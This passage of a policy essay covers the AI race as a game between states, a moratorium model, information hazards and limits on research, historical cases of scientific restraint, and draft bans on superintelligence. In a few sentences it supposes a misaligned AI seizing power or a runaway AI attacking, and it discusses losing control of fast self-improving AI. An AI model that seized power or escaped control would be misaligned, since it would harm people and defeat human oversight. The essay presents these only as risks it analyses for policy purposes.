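Wang replied that "this path is not inevitable" (ETV Bharat, *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang*, 2026). He said Meta had delayed its Muse model for months, and Mark Zuckerberg had urged all laboratories, including Meta's, to devote most of their computing power to serving customers rather than to AI that improves itself. The delay is evidence that a company can hold back without being forced to. Zuckerberg's proposal is harder to assess because outsiders would need to know how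 each company divides its chips between the two uses.

### The case for racing

For states, the argument is usually that a hostile power will get there first. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, set out the case for racing before arguing against it. In their terms, a state races if its main aim in AI policy is to reach AGI before anyone else. They find four assumptions behind the case:

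1. AGI, or some other very powerful form of AI, is feasible soon.
2. A state that controls AGI when its competitors do not gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to dominate the world.
3. Every state's security and prosperity depend on who gains that advantage.
4. Another state is already racing, or probably will.

The argument depends on all four premises. If AGI were decades away, there would be no hurry, and if it gave no decisive advantage, the loser could catch up later.

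Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum model the resulting choice as a game between two states, each of which can race or hold back. They revise the payoffs as they add their objections. The table shows what one state receives in each version.

| Version | Both hold back | It races alone | It holds back alone | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Racing is more dangerous | 3 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
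| Winning is worth less | 3 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Cooperation brings gains | 5 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

With the original payoffs, a state whose rival holds back gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If the rival races, the state gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, so it is the dominant strategy. Both states therefore race and get 2 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma.

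### When racing stops being the best choice

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue that racing makes catastrophe more likely, because a state in a hurry takes fewer precautions. A misaligned AI might seize power, or a small group might use an obedient one to do so. A state that feared losing might start a war to stop the winner. Rapid disruption might cause society to collapse, or people might gradually hand control to machines. Solving alignment would remove only the danger of a misaligned AI seizing power. AI could also weaken nuclear deterrence by helping a state find its enemy's submarines, which would make a first strike more tempting.

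The payoff when both states race therefore falls from 2 to 1. Racing is still the dominant strategy, because 1 is better than 0. Making a race more dangerous doesn't change a selfish state's best choice as long as it would rather race than be dominated by the other state.

Next they question whether the winner would gain a decisive advantage, and reduce the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3. They say racing is then no longer dominant, which is strictly true because a state whose rival holds back now gets 3 either way. But racing is still better if the rival races, so a state with any doubt that its rival will hold back would still race. Holding back is the better choice only if racing alone has a lower payoff than mutual restraint and the state is confident enough that its rival will hold back too.

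The danger of racing could bring that about without any doubt about the value of winning, because a state that races alone also takes fewer precautions. Suppose racing alone is worth 4 if it succeeds but has a probability *r* of ending in a catastrophe worth −*K*. It pays less than mutual restraint if

4(1 − *r*) − *Kr* < 3, which means *r* > 1/(4 + *K*).

The risk has to exceed 25% if a catastrophe is no worse than being dominated (*K* = 0), but only 10% if *K* is 6. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that only the order of their payoffs matters, so this new calculation illustrates the reasoning but doesn't measure the actual threshold.

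In the final version, cooperation raises the payoff for mutual restraint to 5, because states could share safety research and would be less likely to go to war. Each state now does best by holding back if the other does and by racing if the other races. If *p* is the probability that the rival holds back, the expected payoff is 5*p* for holding back and 3*p* + (1 − *p*) for racing. Holding back is therefore better if *p* is more than one third. The 5 is the least certain number in the table, since Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum do not assess how likely states are to cooperate as much as it requires.

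They also dispute the fourth assumption. In 2025, they argued that no real race had begun, because governments were investing little in frontier AI and companies were still giving away many advanced models. A state that starts racing might therefore provoke the rival it fears into racing too. But Roussel and colleagues mention that the head of Alibaba, a Chinese company, has announced a plan to reach superintelligence, with more than $53 billion of investment. This is evidence of the company's ambitions, but not necessarily of the Chinese government's.

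### A model of a moratorium

Roussel and colleagues developed the argument further in May 2026. Their paper has not been peer-reviewed, and its authors include Dung and two people at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition. In their model, two states each choose to race or to pause. A state that races is more likely to win, but if it does win there is a 15% chance of catastrophe for both. A state that pauses can still win, more slowly and with no risk. The choice depends on four variables:

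- the capability gap between the leading state and the other
- the winner's advantage *W*, from 0 (losing safely is as good as winning) to 1 (the winner takes everything)
- the cost *C* of an uncontrolled superintelligence, on a scale where winning safely is worth 1
- the uncertainty *σ* about whether and how anyone can build a superintelligence.

A mutual pause is stable if neither state would gain by breaking it. For each state, that requires

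*C* ≥ *W*/(1 − *s*) × (1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/*σ*)) × *q* − 1

Here *s* is the chance that a winner that raced avoids catastrophe (0.85), and *q* is the rival's chance of winning if both pause. The more likely the rival is to win, the more a state gains by racing, so the weaker state has more reason to break the pause.

The paper gives the formulas and plots the results. These are the thresholds for two equally capable states, newly calculated from the formulas:

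| *W* | *σ* | A mutual pause is stable if *C* is at least | Pausing is best even if the rival races if *C* is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Roussel and colleagues describe four strategic worlds. With the numbers in the first row, a cost below 1.6 produces Preemption, in which both states race. Between 1.6 and 8.9 they are in Trust, where each will pause if it expects the other to. Above 8.9 they are in Safe Harmony, where each pauses whatever the other does. The fourth world, Subversion, arises when one state is well ahead. The leader is safe enough to pause, but the other races because it sees a chance to overtake.

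They write that the space for a moratorium "currently appears limited", but do not estimate its size. The thresholds look surprisingly easy to meet. A government would only have to think an uncontrolled superintelligence is 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good, and most governments would presumably think human extinction is far worse than that.

But the model assumes that racing carries a 15% risk, and that a state that takes less risk also gains less speed. For a government that believes it can gain the same speed advantage with only a 1% risk, the first threshold would rise from 1.6 to about 38. The disagreement is then mostly about how dangerous racing is, which the experts' estimates do not settle. The model also favours a moratorium by assuming that pausing eliminates the risk.

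Roussel and colleagues argue that governments are becoming more worried. They cite the Biden administration's 2023 order on AI safety, the declaration that 28 countries signed at Bletchley Park that year, and the safety institutes that several governments then founded. But Donald Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so the trend is less steady than these examples suggest. Roussel and colleagues also acknowledge that more competitors would probably make a moratorium harder to sustain, and that politicians who face elections may neglect their country's long-term interests.

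### Secret projects and short leads

A state that agrees to pause has to worry that its rival will continue in secret. Inspections could help because frontier training still needs huge data centres, which are hard to hide. However, better algorithms may eventually make smaller sites sufficient. Without reliable verification, a state might think its rival is too likely to cheat for a pause to be worthwhile. Penalties such as severe sanctions could partly make up for the lack of trust by reducing what a state would gain from cheating.

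Secrecy also makes deterrence dangerous. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should threaten to sabotage any rival project that approaches superintelligence, with military strikes as a last resort. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think such threats might buy time, but warn that a state could start a nuclear war by bombing a rival's data centre in the mistaken belief that a dangerous system was being trained there.

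How long a lead would last is also uncertain. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that rivals could catch up by stealing a model's weights or by training their own systems on its answers. AI companies' security was generally thought to be at level two or three out of five, where level five can stop the most determined attacks by powerful states. If leads are short, winning is worth less and the case for racing is weaker.

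The strongest reply is that AI could speed up its own development so much that a lead of a few months became overwhelming. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum answer that people would be more likely to lose control of AI that improved so quickly, and a state that lost control of its AI would gain nothing from its lead.

### An authoritarian winner

Many supporters of racing fear most that a dictatorship would use superintelligence to rule the world permanently. The table's payoff of 0 for holding back alone may understate how bad that would be. If that payoff were −5, with the others as in the final version, a state would need to be more than 75% confident that its rival was holding back, up from 33%, for holding back to be its better choice. So someone who thinks a rival's win would very likely lead to a permanent dictatorship has a serious reason to race.

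That reason assumes the winner controls the system. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it makes little difference which country builds it. If the payoff for mutual racing were also −5, holding back would be at least as good as racing, whatever the rival did. A democracy's victory also might not protect its citizens from tyranny, because a small group inside the country could use the system to seize power.

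### What the governments are doing

The American government has openly chosen to compete. Its 2025 AI Action Plan has "Winning the Race" in its title and, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, calls it "imperative" that the United States and its allies win.

It is also talking to China. At a summit in September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to start a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). They also agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026).

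In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and China expect to use the dialogue to share methods for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report by the Russian state agency Sputnik. He also said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

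None of these aims would require either country to slow down. The incident channel could still make an accidental war less likely, since a government that detected an attack by a runaway AI could ask whether its rival had ordered it. Shared testing methods might also help the two governments agree on how dangerous the systems are. In Roussel and colleagues' model, that judgement largely determines whether a moratorium serves their interests.

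## Whether knowledge itself may be restricted

If somebody would use a recipe for superintelligence soon after it existed, people who want to prevent its use have a reason to prevent its discovery. Many scientists would object that knowledge is neutral and that only its use can be wrong. In "Unacceptable Images," the first chapter of *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher attributes this view to people he calls the scientific faithful. In their view, researchers find out how nature works, and society is responsible for what it does with the results.

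### A recipe anyone could follow

Kitcher tests the view by imagining that a scientist discovers how to cook broccoli, bananas and bluefish so that they explode with far more force than the Hiroshima bomb. Anyone could buy the ingredients. Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would commit mass destruction whatever the punishment, which comes to at least 8,000 people worldwide. People who used the recipe would be to blame for the explosions, but the scientist could foresee them, so publishing it would also be wrong. Although a fact by itself harms nobody, discovering and publishing it are actions, which can be right or wrong.

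Kitcher expects the faithful to accept this and call it an extreme case. They would say that usually nobody can predict what a discovery will lead to, so the value of the knowledge should decide whether to pursue it. He answers that having no practical aims doesn't protect researchers from moral criticism unless they also have a good reason for ignoring what others will do with their results. A physicist working on the most abstract theories of matter probably has such a reason, but capability researchers at a company that says it wants to build a superintelligence do not, because their employer has announced what it wants to use their results for.

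Following a recipe for superintelligence would at first take a huge data centre, unlike following the bluefish recipe. But if algorithmic progress halved the required compute every year, a training run that cost $10 billion would cost about $10 million ten years later. The people who followed the recipe also wouldn't need to be malicious to cause harm. They might just wrongly believe they could control the result, and far more than one person in a million could make that mistake.

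### Information hazards

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom calls it a data hazard when the danger comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus or, in AI, the weights of a dangerous model. In an idea hazard, the general idea is enough, because competent people can work out the details. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help others copy it. A company that built a superintelligence and kept every detail secret would still have shown its rivals that the research was worth funding.

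Drawing attention to facts that are already public can also be dangerous, and clumsy attempts to suppress information draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former British intelligence officer, which became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it.

Information also leaks to rivals. Suppose leaks prevent a country's weapons from ever being more than one generation ahead of its enemy's. Inventing new generations faster then wouldn't increase its lead, and both countries would end up with more destructive weapons. Bostrom concludes that the leader may do best to advance as slowly as it can while keeping an acceptable lead. The same would be true of a leading AI company whose rivals could copy each new model within months.

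### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's 2019 paper compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck.

The vulnerable world hypothesis is that the urn contains at least one black ball. More precisely, if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world changes how it governs itself. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of humanity, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over a decade. The needed change is to leave what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition, in which:

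- states cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what almost everyone condemns
- no mechanism reliably makes states cooperate when their security is at stake
- people have very varied motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

A technology can be a black ball even if it is not easy to use. It could give a few powerful states a strong incentive to do something terrible, such as strike first in a nuclear war, or tempt billions of people into small acts that together are ruinous. It could also cause disaster by accident, even if everyone had agreed to go ahead. In 1942, physicists worried that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere, and correctly calculated that it would not. In 1954, another group predicted that a hydrogen bomb would explode with a force of about 6 megatons. The actual force was 15 megatons, because they had wrongly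 assumed that one form of lithium would not contribute. If the 1942 calculation had wrongly ruled out igniting the atmosphere, humanity would not have survived. A superintelligence could be a black ball because companies and states race to build it, or because cautious builders make an error of this kind.

Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it is false. Even if it is true, ignorance of a particular technology is safer than knowledge only if several further things hold:

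1. People cannot undo the discovery.
2. Using it is cheap enough, or tempting enough, that somebody will.
3. Defences arrive later than the danger.
4. Holding back keeps the world ignorant for long enough to matter.

Discoveries are hard to undo, but people sometimes lose a skill. In the 2000s, American weapons makers took years to relearn how to produce Fogbank, a classified material used in nuclear warheads. A recipe for superintelligence would also include a lot of craft, so dispersing the team might set others back, though probably not permanently. Using the recipe would be expensive at first but very tempting. It is hardest to judge whether defences would lag, because the same research might show how to align the system. If it did, having the knowledge could be safer than lacking it. How long the world would go without the recipe depends on how many others are looking for it, and several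 rich companies currently are.

Bostrom doubts that restricting knowledge can do much. He writes that halting technological development altogether would itself be an existential catastrophe, and he calls censorship at best a stopgap because others can rediscover what the censor hides. He does favour slowing dangerous technologies relative to protective ones, which makes sense only if people can guess which technologies are dangerous before developing them. In his metaphor, inventions are balls drawn from an urn and their colour represents how harmful they are, so he suggests imagining that a ball's texture gives a clue to its colour.

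For black balls that anyone could use, Bostrom thinks the more general protection is policing so thorough that everyone might wear a necklace of cameras and microphones. A comment on the essay *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* points out that he calls mass surveillance necessary only if such a technology exists. Bostrom also writes that the less probable the hypothesis is, the weaker the reason to introduce such surveillance. A limit on research into one technology seems mild by comparison, which is an argument for restricting the research early, while only a few organisations can do it.

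### The case for free inquiry

The classic defence of open discussion is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), which gives four reasons for it. An opinion that people want to silence may be true. If it is false, it may still contain part of the truth. Even when the accepted opinion is entirely true, people who never have to defend it will hold it as a prejudice, and may forget what it means.

Kitcher argues that Mill was mainly concerned with opinions about how to live, such as religious beliefs, so his reasons do not automatically protect scientific research. But according to *Two Millian Arguments* (Eigi 2012), the philosopher Helen Longino thinks Mill meant to include science. On either reading, Mill's reasons apply to opinions, which discussion can correct. A dangerous recipe does harm because it works, and debate cannot change whether it works. Mill's reasons do apply to claims that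 superintelligence is near, or that people could control it. A government that suppressed research into those claims would have to decide what to do about superintelligence based on untested beliefs.

Kitcher also uses Mill to argue that some research is wrong. In *An Argument About Free Inquiry* (1997), which he later reworked for the book, he considers studies of whether a disadvantaged group is naturally less suited to desirable jobs. Suppose the evidence is inconclusive, so a careful reader would give the claim a probability of about 50%, but old prejudices lead most people to treat it as almost certain. The group then loses respect and public support. Evidence against the claim brings the group no comparable gain, because people largely ignore it. For Mill, the most important freedom is to pursue our own good in our own way without depriving others of theirs. Kitcher concludes that scientists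 should not do research that would probably reduce that freedom for people who already have less of it.

He nevertheless opposes a ban, because it would make the harm worse. People would assume that the authorities were hiding an unpleasant truth, and the researchers could present themselves as heirs of Galileo. He thinks withdrawing public money would probably have the same effect. He doesn't expect conscience to solve the problem either, since the scientists most attracted to the research are the least likely to accept his argument.

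According to Eigi, Robert Talisse and Scott Aikin objected that even voluntary restraint would leave the field to researchers who believe in innate inferiority. Kitcher replied that in some cases nobody else would take up the work, and that in others conscientious scientists could still expose errors in that work.

Only part of this argument applies to superintelligence. A ban on research into racial differences fails because it makes people suspicious, and their suspicion spreads the harmful belief itself. Suspicion that a government is hiding a recipe for superintelligence might lead more people to search for one, but they would still need the chips to use it. The objection about less scrupulous researchers is much stronger here, because the criticism that discredits a bad study can't disable a working system. Eigi's solution, a more diverse scientific community with more criticism, has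 the same limit. It would help people find errors in a safety claim, but it might also help them improve the recipe.

Bostrom's 2011 paper suggests that the best reason for an absolute commitment to free inquiry may itself be based on an information hazard. Norms of truth-seeking are fragile, and each convenient exception makes the next easier. This is a reason to keep any restriction narrow and state its purpose publicly.

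### Who would judge

Somebody has to decide which knowledge is too dangerous. Researchers tend to overrate the value of their own field, so Bostrom suggests involving outsiders. But officials who work with secrets are biased toward secrecy. Bostrom quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz, who observed that many insiders get their power mainly from access to classified information, so they unsurprisingly see publication as a threat. A company that keeps a method secret for safety also keeps it from competitors, and outsiders can't easily tell whether safety or competitive advantage was the main motive.

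Someone judging whether knowledge is too dangerous to share may also need that knowledge to assess it. Bostrom imagines that Leo Szilard, the physicist who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Few of his colleagues would listen if he asked them to stop publishing without telling them why, but telling them would spread the secret.

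Judges can avoid learning restricted knowledge if they can describe the forbidden result without knowing how to achieve it, as when a law forbids anyone to make a smallpox virus. This is harder when they must decide whether a new training method brings superintelligence dangerously close, because they would have to understand the method and might have to test it. They would then become a target for spies, and might also leak the method themselves. If 100 people knew the secret and each independently had a 2% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

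### Four precedents

Scientists have held back dangerous work before. In early 1939, Leo Szilard asked physicists in several countries not to publish experiments on whether splitting a uranium atom releases enough neutrons to split others. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published that spring. Szilard and Enrico Fermi then published their results. Restraint became effective in 1940, when American scientists set up a committee to screen papers on fission, and journals delayed some of them until after the war.

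Szilard persuaded colleagues to keep some results secret, including Fermi's measurements on graphite, a material that can help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite was unsuitable and relied on scarce heavy water, though historians disagree about how much this slowed them. But in 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on fission, inferred from this that the Americans were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949 with help from spies, though Bostrom writes that it would have succeeded within another year or two without them. The secrecy never kept the knowledge from the American government, which used it to build the bomb.

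The recombinant DNA pause restricted experiments, not papers. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other biologists asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, such as those that gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics. As far as anyone knows, researchers complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and replaced most of the pause with safety rules that were stricter for riskier experiments. No known epidemic followed, and regulators later relaxed the rules. The pause is good evidence that scientists can stop together for seven months, but weak evidence that stopping prevented a disaster, because the danger turned out smaller than many had feared.

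In 2011, teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets. An American advisory board read both papers and, in December, asked the journals to leave out the details of the methods. The board changed its mind in March 2012, partly because nobody had a workable way to give the details only to those who needed them. Both papers were out in full by June. Flu researchers also agreed to pause such experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The review came too late to prevent the discovery and could only delay its spread, by about six months.

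The call not to create mirror life came much earlier in the research. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* against making bacteria from mirror images of natural molecules. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria, which could then spread through people, animals and plants. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells, asked that nobody create them without compelling evidence of safety. They published a long account of the danger, accepting that this would draw attention to it. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least ten years away, so it is too early to tell whether the restraint will last.

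| Case | Who could do the work | Commercial reward | Could people recognise the dangerous step in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission | Several leading physics laboratories | Small at the time | Largely: enough neutrons for a chain reaction |
| Recombinant DNA | A growing number of biology laboratories | Small in 1974, large within a decade | No, the risks were guesses |
| H5N1 | A few specialised flu laboratories | Small | Yes: spread between mammals through the air |
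| Mirror life | Nobody yet | Small for living cells | Yes: a mirror cell that reproduces |
| Superintelligence | Nobody yet, though a few companies are trying | Enormous | No |

Superintelligence resembles the cases in which restraint worked, at least for a time, because few organisations are at the frontier. It differs from them in its commercial reward. Berg's colleagues risked a delay to their research, whereas an AI company that stopped could lose most of its value. Chemists can also study mirror-image molecules as possible drugs without making a living mirror cell. Narrow AI might similarly offer some of the benefits of superintelligence, but it is much less clear how many.

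An equally serious difference is that AI research has no visible threshold. A biologist can tell whether a mirror cell has reproduced, but an AI developer can't tell in advance which training run will produce a superintelligence. A restriction would therefore have to limit a proxy, such as training compute, to well below the dangerous level, which would forbid some harmless research.

### When publication helps defenders

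Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask when publishing research prevents more misuse than it causes. Publication contributes less to misuse if attackers would have found the knowledge anyway, or if they lack the skill and money to apply it. It therefore gives the most help to attackers in what they call a "Goldilocks zone", who can use a result but couldn't discover it themselves. For knowledge of how to build superintelligence, these would probably be governments and companies just behind the frontier.

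The gain for defenders depends on whether they would have known about the danger anyway, how many people will work on a solution, whether an effective one exists, and how easily it can spread. For software flaws, the answers are often favourable. Suppose that publishing a flaw raises the number of attackers from 10 to 30, but a patch cuts each attacker's chance of success from 90% to 10%. The expected number of successful attacks falls from 9 to 3. In 2003, a researcher showed how to work out the master key to a building from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. If nobody could afford the replacement, the same increase in attackers would raise the expected number of successes from 9 to 27. (The figures are illustrations.)

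Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that openness probably improves security less in AI than in software. Superintelligence fits their model only loosely, because they mainly consider deliberate misuse, and the greater danger may come from builders who mean well. Publishing a working alignment method would be like releasing a software patch, but it would protect people only if every developer used it. Without such a method, publishing how to build superintelligence would let more people build it without making anyone safer.

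They also reject the excuse that another team will soon publish the same result. They argue that researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. That is the right question for a journal or a company setting a policy, but the argument doesn't show that one team's silence would make a difference.

Bostrom's *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) distinguishes between kinds of openness. Sharing safety measures and being open about goals plausibly benefits both present and future generations. Sharing source code, science and perhaps information about capabilities could make the AI race closer, which Bostrom thinks would make it more likely that the winner would have no time for any safety method that causes delay. For example, a developer with a 12-month lead could spend six months on safety and still finish first, but not if openness cut its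 lead to two months.

Secrecy also has a political danger. Krakovna (2016) acknowledges in *Clopen AI* that many people justifiably fear concentrating the power to create AGI and determine its values. Publishing safety methods does little to reduce that concentration, while instructions for building AGI would reduce it by giving more people the means to cause a catastrophe.

### From GPT-2 to the present

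The first big argument about withholding an AI model concerned GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI feared that people would use it to mass-produce fake news and reviews, so it released only a small version at first, then larger ones in stages until November. It called this "an experiment in responsible disclosure", borrowing a term from computer security. Meanwhile, two master's students at Brown University built and published their own version to show that the delay was futile.

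The critics' reasons for favoring publication were not always consistent. Shevlane and Dafoe recount that Richard Socher, chief scientist at Salesforce, first objected to the delay because such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he said that such models were dangerous and that researchers needed access to guard against them. The feared flood of fake text from GPT-2 did not arrive, so the episode is weak evidence of how well a delay works against a serious threat. It did show that developers could choose not to publish a model immediately.

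Secrecy about methods has since become normal at the leading American companies. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, data and training method, citing competition and safety. In 2025 and 2026, the leading laboratories typically published test scores, policies for handling dangerous capabilities, reports on each major model's risks, and some safety research, but mostly withheld the weights of their best models and the details of their training. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun to delay some papers on generative AI by six months. Some safety researchers also hold back results that might speed up capability research.

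This looks like the division Bostrom recommended, but commercial interest alone would produce something similar. The division is also incomplete. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with a model called o1 how much reinforcement learning could improve a model's reasoning, but kept its method secret. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released the weights of its R1 model and a paper on how it had used such training, though not its training data. DeepSeek may have been close already, but o1 at least confirmed that the approach worked.

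Secrecy between companies slows the spread of a recipe but leaves each company free to keep looking for one. Outsiders also find it harder to see how close the companies are. Anthropic may well have been prudent to remove evidence from METR's report, but the cuts left the public less able to judge whether the company should continue.

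## What a ban on superintelligence research would cover

To stop companies from looking for a way to build superintelligence, governments would have to specify in writing which research is forbidden. The most detailed attempt to do this is the international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025, which would limit both the size of training runs and research on improving them.

### Limits on training

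The agreement bans training any model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP of compute. Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP need approval, and inspectors monitor them. Smaller runs need no permission.

The upper limit is low by present standards. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, which was not the most capable model even when it came out in 2025, took about five times that much compute to train. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risks only above 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a cautious figure because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and too high a limit could be disastrous. People could keep using existing models, and the parties could change the limits later.

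Governments would enforce the limits by tracking chips, because frontier training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips that only a few suppliers make. Officials would locate existing chips using sales records, electricity use and informants, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025), or the equivalent, outside a monitored site.

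Some useful AI would exceed the limits. The company EvolutionaryScale used slightly more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train ESM3, a model that designs new proteins. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the structures of proteins, took far less, about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP according to the research group Epoch AI, so its makers would not have needed permission. The agreement makes exceptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars, but an exception would help a project like ESM3 only if it also lifted the compute limit. Someone would also have to decide whether a model that designs proteins counts as safe, since a similar model might help to design a toxin.

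### Why limits on chips are not enough

Suppose governments enforced these limits perfectly but left research alone. Algorithmic progress would then let people do more with the compute they were still allowed. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, a run of 10²² FLOP will match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs after

*t* = ln 100 / ln *r* years.

Scher and colleagues put *r* at 3, which gives about 4.2 years. If *r* were 6, it would take about 2.6 years. By then, a run small enough to need no approval could produce a model as capable as the largest the agreement would allow today. Both times, like the other worked figures below, are new calculations.

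The threefold figure comes from a 2024 study of language models by Anson Ho and colleagues, who estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months (95% confidence interval roughly 5 to 14 months). Across that interval, the catch-up takes 2.8 to 7.8 years. In 2025, Hans Gundlach and colleagues reported that most of the measured gain came from methods that help large training runs much more than small ones. If they are right, small models have improved far more slowly than the average suggests, and runs below the lower limit would stay harmless for longer. Restrictions on research would then be less urgent, but the limits would still fail eventually.

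The rule about 16 chips would weaken in the same way. If each chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, about half an H100's peak speed at low precision, 16 chips would perform about 10²² FLOP in a week and 10²⁴ FLOP in two years. Few people would run a secret project for two years to produce a model that was out of date when they started. But if training efficiency tripled every year, then after three years the same result would take 27 days.

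Progress also comes in jumps. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. Another advance of that size would shorten the wait from 4.2 years to about 2.4. Governments could respond to steady progress by lowering the limits every year, but they might have no warning of a jump.

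All frontier models now depend on deep learning, the training of large networks of weights. Scher and colleagues also worry that a different approach might need so little compute that controls on chips would hardly matter. Another of their concerns is that some recent models give better answers when they compute for longer after training, which a limit on training would not restrict.

If the compute needed to build superintelligence kept falling, officials would eventually have to monitor ordinary home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this could be done and think it would be wrong to try. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but consider it less intrusive than such monitoring.

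### What nobody could study

The agreement would restrict research that makes frontier models more capable or cheaper to train, and research that makes cheating easier to hide. For example, it would restrict work on training one large model across hundreds of small, scattered sites, because inspectors look for large concentrations of chips. Work on other approaches to AI would be allowed until one of them seemed likely to lead to superintelligence.

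Outside these areas, people could apply existing AI and build specialised systems. Anyone permitted to train a model between the two limits would have to use approved methods, perhaps from a published list. An unfamiliar algorithm in such a training run would be evidence that somebody had done forbidden research.

These categories are hard to apply because researchers often do not know what their discoveries will make possible. Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017 and tested it mainly on translating English into German and French. A year later, OpenAI used it for the first GPT model. An exemption for narrow applications might well have allowed the original work, since translation is a narrow, harmless application. A rule strict enough to stop that work would also have forbidden much ordinary translation research.

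Scher and colleagues hope the restriction would do negligible damage outside AI, but accept that it may have to be "somewhat broad within AI". With a list of approved methods, people would at least know what they were allowed to do, but every method not yet approved would be forbidden, including harmless ones.

### The American and British bills

Each of the two bills of September 2026 applies to only one country, but both would commit their governments to seek a worldwide ban. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* describes the British measure, written with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg, as a first step towards an international agreement.

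Sanders and Casar changed their definition of superintelligence in September. Their summary of 3 September set the low bar of matching humans and also covered any system that someone could easily modify to reach it. The version they introduced on 23 September covers an AI that exceeds human performance "across most domains", or one able to destroy or disempower humanity, according to Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A system that only equals people, as AGI would, no longer clearly falls under the first clause. That clause would still cover a system slightly better than people at most things and poor at the rest, even though few of its users would call it a superintelligence.

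Besides the permanent ban, the American bill would pause the development of advanced AI until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

ControlAI's draft makes it a crime to develop a superintelligence, to help someone else develop one, or to take a reckless risk of doing either. It has no general pause, but it does restrict four "precursor skills": hacking, manipulating people, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technologies such as biological weapons. Deliberately improving any of them counts as helping to develop a superintelligence.

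| | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it forbids | Developing or deploying a superintelligence | Developing, deploying or operating one |
| Maximum prison sentence | 20 years | Life |
| Penalty for companies | "Corporate death penalty" | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, plus daily fines |
| What happens to the system | Destruction under official supervision | Forfeiture and destruction |
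| Introduced | 23 September 2026 | 8 September 2026 |

The sponsors compare the American prison term with existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A corporate death penalty usually means the state dissolves the company.

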